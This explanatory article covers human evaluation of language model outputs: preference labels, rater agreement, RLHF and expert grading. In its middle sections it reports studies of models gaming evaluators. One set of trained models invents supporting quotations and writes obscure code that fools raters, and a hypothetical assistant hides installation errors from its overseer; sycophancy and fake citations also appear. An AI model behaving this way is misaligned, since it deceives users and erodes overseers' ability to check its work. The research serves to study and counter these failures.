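# Human evaluation of language model outputs beyond preference labels: expert grading and verification

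## How people judge model outputs, and what a preference label records

In human evaluation of language models, people judge the text produced by these models, which are programs that answer or continue a piece of text. Developers need these judgments to measure whether a new model is better than the old one, or fit for some use, and to train models towards outputs that people rate highly. Anyone who gives such a judgment is a rater, whatever their training. Crowd raters do much of this work. Companies recruit them in large numbers through online platforms, and they have no qualification in the subject of the task. They usually supply a preference label, which records which of two outputs the rater liked better.

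### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a parent types, "My six-week-old has a temperature of 38.4°C. What should I do?" and a model produces two answers. Answer A is a warm, well-organised paragraph saying that fevers are common in babies, that a dose of infant paracetamol and a sponge-down will help, and that the parent should see a doctor if the fever lasts beyond two days. Answer B, in two flat sentences, tells the parent to ring the urgent medical line now and not to give paracetamol at this age. A crowd rater reads both, finds A kinder and more complete, and creates the preference label by clicking on A.

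Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preference labels to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts (ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons). The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like a given answer to a prompt. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers in place of human raters. The training algorithm then raised the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty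 for drifting too far from the model's starting point.

The link between clicks and numbers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score s and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The formula can be rearranged to convert a win rate into a score gap: sA - sB = ln(P/(1 - P)). If 17 out of 20 raters choose the warm answer about the fever, P is 0.85 and the gap is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. Ouyang and colleagues report the same 85% win rate for their largest InstructGPT model against GPT-3. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one unit of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points, so an 85% win rate is a lead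 of roughly 300 Elo points.

Training the reward model means adjusting it so that the gaps between its scores fit the recorded choices. The loss for each choice is -ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. At a gap of 1.73, the loss is 0.16 if the rater picks A and 1.90 if the rater picks B. Lowering the total loss over all the pairs moves the gaps towards values that match the observed win rates.

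The formula uses only the differences between these scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero by hand, and they put it at the average score of the contractors' own example answers. No point on the scale means "correct", so a difference of 1.73 can separate two wrong answers just as easily as a right answer and a wrong one.

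Preference labels also leave out the stakes. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that a system can win more than half of its comparisons even though people would rather have the other system, if it occasionally fails catastrophically. For example, an assistant that is slightly more pleasant on 95 of 100 questions and dangerous on the other five has a win rate of 95%.

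### Three questions a rater may answer

For the parent's case, Britain's National Health Service advises on its *fever in children* page calling 111, its urgent advice line, if a child under three months has a temperature of 38°C or higher. It advises against sponging down a feverish child, and against giving paracetamol to a child under two months. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, classes babies under three months with that temperature as at high risk of serious illness, but notes that some vaccinations cause fever at that age.

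Now put three different questions to a rater about answer A.

*Which do you like better?* A, for its tone and its detail.

*Is it good by this standard?* That depends on the standard. Say a clinic wants its advice to use plain words, to give a definite next step and to list warning signs. Answer A does the first two and omits the last, so it earns two points out of three. (A standard can of course include accuracy; many leave it to the rater's general impression.)

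*Is it correct?* No, and a parent who followed it would lose two days.

One rater could give all three replies in good faith. The rater needs only a reaction to give the first and a list of criteria to give the second. The third requires medical knowledge or a look at the NHS page, and the ordinary procedure supplies neither. The click on A therefore pushes the trained model both towards being warm and towards recommending paracetamol for six-week-olds.

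In practice, the instructions mix the questions. Bai and colleagues asked crowd raters to choose the "more helpful and honest" reply and told them that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so rankings made on the same screen recorded different priorities at each stage. Raters also used that screen to give a quality score from 1 to 7 and to answer yes-or-no flags, including one for harmful advice. A rater who doesn't know the two-month rule will leave the harmful-advice flag at "no" for answer A.

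Lay readers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Reward models can make the same kind of mistake. When Bai and colleagues tested theirs, it scored a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors far higher than a plain admission of ignorance. This example is weaker evidence because people wrote both answers by hand, which made them unlike the model's training data. But in all three of the confident errors that Bai and colleagues found in that test, the model preferred a fluent, incorrect answer to an admission of ignorance.

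### Reliability, validity and kappa

A set of judgements is *reliable* if different raters, or the same rater on another day, give the same verdict on the same item. It is *valid* if the verdicts measure what the person who commissioned them meant to measure. Reliability is much easier to check because it requires only a second rater, whereas validity requires independent evidence of the right verdict. To check judgements of correctness, one scores the raters against a gold label, which is the best available verdict on an item.

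High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by violence, using rules written with close attention to agreement. They achieved agreement, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights. Similarly, if twenty crowd raters all prefer the warm answer about the fever, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is medically accurate.

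Raw agreement can mislead even as a measure of reliability. Imagine two raters who never read the outputs and each approve 90% of them at random. Both approve the same item 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82% of items while knowing nothing about any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (po - pe)/(1 - pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. For the two idle raters, both are 0.82, so kappa is zero. If the raters started reading and their agreement rose to 91%, kappa would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Kraus and Kroll recommend kappa over percent agreement for two raters, and related statistics (Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha) for larger groups.

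Published figures for preference labels look more modest in this light. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their crowd raters and Anthropic's researchers, and called it poor. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human agreement on 300 sampled pairs came close to 80%. With two options that each win about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of very roughly 0.45, 0.26 and just under 0.6. (That ignores ties, which the projects may have treated differently.)

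How much the disagreement matters depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from things anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, to judgements that draw on a rater's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. An outlying label is an error in the first kind of task, but in the second, disagreement is information about people that is lost when the labels are averaged. The fever question is near the observable end because a written rule settles the main points, while a request for a funny wedding toast is near the other.

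### Four choices that define a method

Human evaluation involves four separate choices: who judges, what the rater sees, what the rater must do before answering, and what form the verdict takes. A preference label comes from one combination of these choices. An evaluation of the fever question could have made all four quite differently.

| Choice | Ordinary preference label | One alternative |
|---|---|---|
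| Who judges | A crowd rater | A children's doctor |
| What the rater sees | The question and two answers | One answer beside the NHS page |
| What the rater must do first | Read both answers | Look up each instruction in the answer |
| What form the verdict takes | A or B | Correct or incorrect, with the faulty sentences marked |

These choices can be made independently, and which one matters most varies with the task. A doctor who glances at two answers and clicks on the nicer one still produces a preference label, though a more expensive one than a crowd rater's. A crowd rater who has the NHS page open and is told to check each sentence would probably catch the paracetamol error without any medical training. If no public page settled the question, the same rater would be unable to check the answer, and the choice in the first row of the table would matter much more.

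The form of the verdict varies most. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes six forms, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions, without claiming that the list is complete. The forms differ in how much information they give the trainer. A correction of answer A would replace the mention of paracetamol with the phone number, whereas a click on B shows only that the rater preferred B, without giving the reason.

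Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averaging ratings on a fixed scale relies on strong assumptions. Raters must treat the steps of the scale as equally wide, and they must agree on what the top and bottom mean. On a scale up to 100, one rater may stay below 10 while another never goes below 90. Rounding to whole points can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rater always rounds up, and privately values every story from system X at 2.1, half of system Y's stories at 2.0, and the other half at 3.0. X's ratings average 3 and Y's average 2.5, although the rater values Y's stories more on average.

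The problem showed up in their own test, which used stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. Averaged five-point ratings recovered two of the five rankings they expected. They recovered all five when they instead showed raters some stories from each of two systems and asked how likely they were to prefer one system to the other. Asking raters to pick the better of two individual outputs also avoids the trouble with scales, but it brings in the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model.

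### Why comparisons became the default

Preference labels came into deep learning from work on game-playing programs and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate or write down as a rule, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. The contractors got a sentence or two of instructions and took three to five seconds per pair. Feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions was enough, and training the backflip took about an hour of human time. In some domains, people found it easier to compare clips than to score them, and the comparisons were just as useful for training the reward model.

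Preference labels for language are also cheap and quick to collect, and they don't require an answer key. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from users, while classification and question answering, where an answer key could exist, made up about 18%. But text is less likely to show raters everything they need to judge it. A rater can judge a backflip from a two-second clip, but whether a paragraph about a baby's fever is right depends on facts that are not on the screen.

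Preference labels still work well when everything that matters is on the screen. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to have its largest advantage where people can easily judge an output but the reasons for their judgment would be hard to program. Tone, humour, and the choice between two rewrites of an awkward email all fit that description. If raters find one version of the email friendlier, then it is friendlier in the sense that matters, at least to people like them.

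Ouyang and colleagues say that their model, InstructGPT, follows the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. A new set of contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same two suppliers. With only one label per pair, it is also impossible to tell a unanimous preference from an even split. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended requests, therefore collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs of answers, while existing datasets typically have about three.

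## What preference labels measure when raters cannot check the answer

One web page would have corrected the rater who preferred the warm answer about the feverish baby. Often no such page exists, or the rater has no time to read it, and the rater has to go by appearance. The case against relying on preference labels in that situation has three premises:

1. Raters who can't check an answer reward the one that looks correct.
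2. On hard tasks, looking correct and being correct often come apart.
3. Training on the raters' judgements pushes the model into that gap, so that it produces more answers that look correct and aren't.

If all three premises hold, training a model on human feedback can raise its ratings without making it more accurate, while making its mistakes harder to spot. The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good, though some effects are small. One experiment directly supports the third, but other researchers dispute its set-up.

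### Confidence and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what goes into a rater's overall impression. One group of crowd raters scored 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they thought important. A second group marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstating something in the request lowered it much less.

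A second experiment suggests that raters often don't notice factual errors, rather than noticing them and not minding much. The researchers told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, hid these instructions from the raters, and then carefully checked 300 examples for each error type. The crowd raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the text was assertive. In cautious text, the crowd raters reported more factual errors than in ordinary outputs, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgments aren't strictly unbiased. Across all the texts, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but we can't tell from this alone whether confidence makes answers seem good or good answers come across as confident.

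Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were off topic but no less factually accurate. Raters still marked them down for factual errors, which suggests that a bad overall impression lowers ratings of specific qualities. A good impression presumably raises them. Length is another surface feature that sways people, including lawyers, as the section on rubrics describes.

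### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake, *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the preference labels that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from those features. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

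Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

But agreement is often the right response, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to judge how far each answer sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments matched human verdicts on about 92% of test examples. They applied it to three collections of preference labels: Anthropic's, the votes of visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has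 raters in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and about 52% in the third. The gap was often widest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that Cheng and colleagues found higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, again with small differences.

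Raters' preference for undeserved agreement seems to depend on who they are, what they rate and what instructions they get. A visitor voting for a favourite chatbot, for example, has a different task from a paid rater in a study about values. This is a weaker claim than the usual one, that people simply prefer flattery and models learn to supply it.

### When looking right and being right come apart

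The second premise is almost trivially true when raters can't see the facts that decide whether an answer is right, as with footnotes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is without checking, and that preference pipelines skip this expensive step. The broken web links that Bai and colleagues' raters liked were an early example.

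Raters make more mistakes on harder questions. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. For each misconception, five crowd raters without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that persuasively agreed. The raters tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 also became less reliable, and on the hardest level it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

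The test was severe because the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions of each false answer and used a reward model to pick the most appealing. The result is much better evidence of how raters handle very persuasive false answers than of how often they encounter them. But the raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to side with the flattering answer. Raters who did hold them might do worse.

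People who know the subject can miss errors too. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human-written ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39% of the time. When asked why they had liked incorrect answers, they mentioned thoroughness and articulate language.

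They chose the human answers the other 65% of the time, so correctness, or something that goes with it, still mattered a good deal. The 52% figure is for a model that OpenAI replaced long ago. The finding about readers may well hold for newer models, but it comes from a small sample of twelve people.

### How training could widen the gap

A rater who is sometimes fooled produces noisy labels, and noise alone would do limited damage. The greater worry is that training optimizes for high scores, and so produces answers that exploit the raters' mistakes.

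Training on raters' preferences could raise both a model's accuracy and the raters' false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Suppose that half of 100 answers are right, and that raters accept 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Their false positive rate is 15/50, or 30%. If training then removes every kind of answer that raters reject, 60 answers remain, and 45 of them are right. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 75%, but raters accept all 15 of the remaining wrong answers, so their false positive rate is now 100%.

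Real training is never this simple, but the example shows that a model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to see. If the task is too hard for the model to improve at, the only change is that its mistakes become harder to see.

The evidence from existing systems is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model in two ways. The model became less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem when they sampled up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, but more likely to do so during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement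 learning began, so preference labels can't be its only cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a bias in preference data skews the reward and then changes the model's behaviour.

### An experiment with real raters

Testing the third premise directly requires the same kind of rater to judge a model before and after training, on questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They distinguish three rewards. The *true reward* is 1 if the output is correct according to the gold label and 0 if it isn't. The *human reward* is the verdict of a person working under a time limit. The *training reward* is the automatic stand-in for human judgement that the model learns from. They hypothesized that the stand-in inherits human weaknesses,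 so a model that learns to exploit it will also fool new raters.

The first task was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Panels of three to five people had determined the right answers with no time limit. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each against a different reward model. The task-specific reward predicted people's verdicts on this kind of argument, and the general reward was based on Chatbot Arena votes.

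The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests. There weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated one. In a pilot study, people had judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

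For QuALITY, the researchers hired 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance platform Upwork. They had dropped ten others after a trial. Each rater had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, such as three dollars instead of one and a half on QuALITY. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after training.

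| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that builds on the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward on QuALITY, compared with the 9.4-point gain in approval. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is higher than the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

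The raters made a serious effort to check the answers. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

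The raters' comments suggest what had changed. The initial model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its invented quotations and statistics supported its choice, and its arguments stayed consistent. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on running a few tests. In one case, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but had a mistake raters could easily find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but it passed every test the rater thought of.

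As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was the cause.

These raters answered the third question from the fever example ("is it correct?") rather than giving preference labels. They had the passage or a working program in front of them and were paid to get it right, but they didn't have enough time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and they had three minutes. Asking raters "which is right?" instead of "which do you like?" does little good if they can't carry out the check.

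The experiment was limited to two small models and a simulated reward for code. Raters with more time or skill might have done better, but the researchers didn't vary either. They also collected only right-or-wrong verdicts and confidence levels, so they couldn't say whether more detailed feedback would resist the effect.

### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had wanted to build on the work, raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They read the published code and found that, on QuALITY, the reward model was not given the passage. It scored the question, the two options and the argument without the text needed to check whether the argument was true.

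The model also lacked information during training, because the code cut each story to roughly its first 480 tokens. The critics estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it. It could hardly have learned to answer correctly, so it could only raise its score by becoming more persuasive.

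Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward experiment. They gave both models the full stories, used a newer version of Llama that could read them, and added instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the missing text greatly affected accuracy, but the original pattern also depended on the model or the prompt.

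The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design, since real raters also work with limited information and can't read long articles in full. The critics answered that the paper doesn't mention this reasoning and presents its set-up as standard RLHF. The critics' argument seems stronger. A reward model with no access to the text is very different from a rater who has three minutes to read it, and a developer who found such a fault would normally fix it. The QuALITY result therefore shows what happens when the training signal contains almost no information about correctness, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in an ordinary pipeline.

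The criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but most problems were complete. The critics also didn't repeat the human study. They showed that accuracy can rise under a sounder set-up, but the remaining errors could still become harder to spot, as the example of the 100 answers shows, and nobody measured the false positive rate for the corrected model. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users.

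### Raters who see only part of what happened

The dispute depends on what the rater can see, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically. In the model, a rater observes only some of what an AI system does, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever course of action seems more valuable given that belief. The trainer then applies ordinary RLHF as if the rater had seen everything.

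One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only the log. The numbers here are invented. A working installation is worth 5 to the user, a broken one −5, and an untouched machine 0. The log is clean after a quiet success, but also after a failure if the assistant has hidden the error messages. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation works, and so values the outcome at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.

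| What the assistant does | What the rater sees | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails and hides the errors | Clean log | −5 | 3 |
| Stops and reports a problem | Report | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds quietly | Clean log | 5 | 3 |
| Succeeds and logs every detail | Long proof of success | 4 | 4 |

(The last row loses a point because the user has to wade through the log.)

If the installation is bound to fail, the assistant should stop and report. RLHF instead trains it to press on and hide the errors, because the rater gives that a 3 instead of a 0. RLHF also trains the assistant to produce the long log when the installation works, because the rater gives that a 4 and gives quiet success, the better behavior, only a 3.

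Lang and colleagues define these two failures through the rater's mistakes. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the rater's value exceeds the true value, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the mistake goes the other way. A system shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the best possible behaviour, it increases the average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. Hiding the errors raises the overestimation from 0 to 8. A system shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimation error while lowering the true value. The long log cuts the underestimation from 2 to 0 but lowers the true value by one point. "Deceptive" here refers only to the gap between appearance and fact and does not imply intention.

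Their main theorem states that when RLHF in this setting converges on suboptimal behaviour, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, on average, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. If the trained behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, this difference is larger for the trained behaviour, so it must involve more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

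The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who always sees the same thing when the same thing happens. It also assumes that the rater chooses by a Bradley-Terry rule applied to the believed values, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic because real people make further mistakes. They also show that a trainer who knows what the rater could see and what the rater believed about the rest can sometimes recover the true values. In other cases, several sets of values fit the same choices, and no amount of such feedback can show which set is correct.

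A rater who sees a single answer but not the facts behind it is in a similar position. The theory also explains why a model may pad its answers with reassuring detail, which, like the long log, is easy to mistake for quality.

### Why more raters don't cure a shared error

The obvious remedy for an unreliable rater is to hire several and take a majority vote. Whether that helps depends on which side of one half the raters start from. Suppose nine raters judge an answer as right or wrong, each has a probability p of giving the correct verdict, and their verdicts are independent. The majority is correct if at least five of them are:

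P(majority correct) = sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k)

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of nine. If p is 0.6, the majority is correct about 73% of the time. If p is 0.4, it is correct about 27% of the time, which is worse than a single rater, and with 25 raters it is correct only about 15% of the time. Voting amplifies the raters' existing tendency, a result dating to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The raters in the task-specific QuALITY condition of Wen and colleagues were right 41.5% of the time after training, which is below the 50% needed for voting to help.

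Raters are independent if, for a given answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. They lose this independence when they confer or all consult the same wrong web page. In the extreme case, nine raters who are each correct 60% of the time always make the same mistakes, and their majority verdict is also correct only 60% of the time.

Taking a majority vote can lower accuracy even when the average rater is right more than half the time. Suppose half the answers in a batch are easy, and each rater judges 90% of them correctly. The other half contain a plausible error, and each rater judges only 30% of those correctly. The average rater scores 60%. But the majority of nine raters is correct on nearly all of the easy answers and about 10% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. The majority does worse than a single rater, even though the raters didn't confer, because most of them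 misjudge the same answers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to improve a reward model. That is sound advice for misconceptions that most raters see through, but when most raters are fooled, extra votes make the wrong label look more certain. *Artificial Hivemind* collects 25 labels per pair for a different purpose, to measure how much people's tastes differ, so it doesn't treat the majority's choice as a fact. When labels are meant to record which answer is correct, extra votes help on hard answers only if a rater is more likely to be right than wrong. That takes better-informed raters: people who know the subject, have a source to read, can test the answer, or get help from an AI critique.

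## Grading by domain experts

In expert grading, people qualified in the subject judge an output, with enough time to work through it. Hiring such people is the most direct way to get better-informed raters. For example, a pediatrician might spend ten minutes checking each instruction in a warmly worded answer about a feverish baby.

Studies that use expert graders tend to change several things at once. The experts know more than crowd raters, but they usually also get more time, better tools (such as a search engine or a spreadsheet) and a stronger incentive to be right. Sometimes they also get a reference answer, which is a correct or expert-written answer to compare the output with. Because these differ in cost, it is useful to know which of them improves the grading most. In a medical study, for example, if most of the benefit comes from the reference answer, one doctor could write it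 and crowd raters could do the grading, but if it comes from the experts' knowledge, the doctor has to grade as well.

No single advantage seems to be enough for graders to catch errors reliably. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study knew the subject, and the raters in Wen and colleagues' study had the passage and a bonus for correct verdicts, yet both groups missed many errors.

### What knowledge adds

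Some of the clearest evidence on domain knowledge comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well people answer questions rather than how well they grade. People who had or were studying for doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry wrote difficult questions with four options each. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled non-experts with similar training in a different field. The non-experts could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

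The non-experts weren't short of time, tools or general ability, so most of the gap probably comes from knowing the field. But the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because the writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. The fever question would never have qualified, since anyone with a search engine can find the NHS page. (GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, which later models have left far behind.)

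To see how this gap would affect grading, suppose a model picks one of the four options, and a rater accepts its choice only if it matches the rater's own. Suppose also that raters who are wrong are equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options, and that half of the model's answers are right.

| Rater | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
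|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert (34% correct) | 34% | 22% | 61% |
| Expert (65% correct) | 65% | 12% | 85% |

The non-expert's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right, since it raises the probability only from 50% to 61%. Real raters also read the model's reasoning, which could help them recognise a right answer they would never have found themselves or lead them to accept a wrong one, so the true figures might be better or worse than these.

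### What a reference answer can replace

A developer can give raters the answer instead of hiring raters who can work it out themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps automatic graders, which are language models that score outputs in place of a person. Human experts supplied the gold labels.

A team of finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, with full reference answers, for a benchmark called BFF-Bench. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, and the reference answer works through the calculation to an expense of $7,875. Six language models answered every question, and the same professionals graded the 960 responses. Another 240 responses, to mathematics and reasoning questions from the older benchmark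 MT-Bench, brought the total to 1,200.

Three qualified graders each marked every response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They had the reference answer and could use any outside source except a chatbot. They had to mark a response "incorrect" if any part of it was wrong. All three agreed that a response was correct, or that it was incorrect, in 54% of cases. Although the questions were designed to have unambiguous answers, 14% of responses produced no consensus or a consensus of "not sure", and the researchers discarded them.

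The automatic graders then received one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the experts.

| Could GPT-4o answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o graded well only when it could answer the question itself. When it couldn't, giving it its own wrong answer as a reference made its grading worse, while giving it a human-written answer restored most of the lost quality. The other four graders showed broadly the same pattern. With a human-written reference, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

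These models are old, and a newer grader could answer more of the questions, but the same problem would remain on harder ones. Developers most need help with grading at the limit of what their models can do, where the grader is likely to be wrong about the same things as the model it grades.

A reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Averaged over the five graders, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified. It fell to 0.46 with no reference and to 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. Bad references also occur in practice. The researchers checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for their MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right result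 by invalid reasoning.

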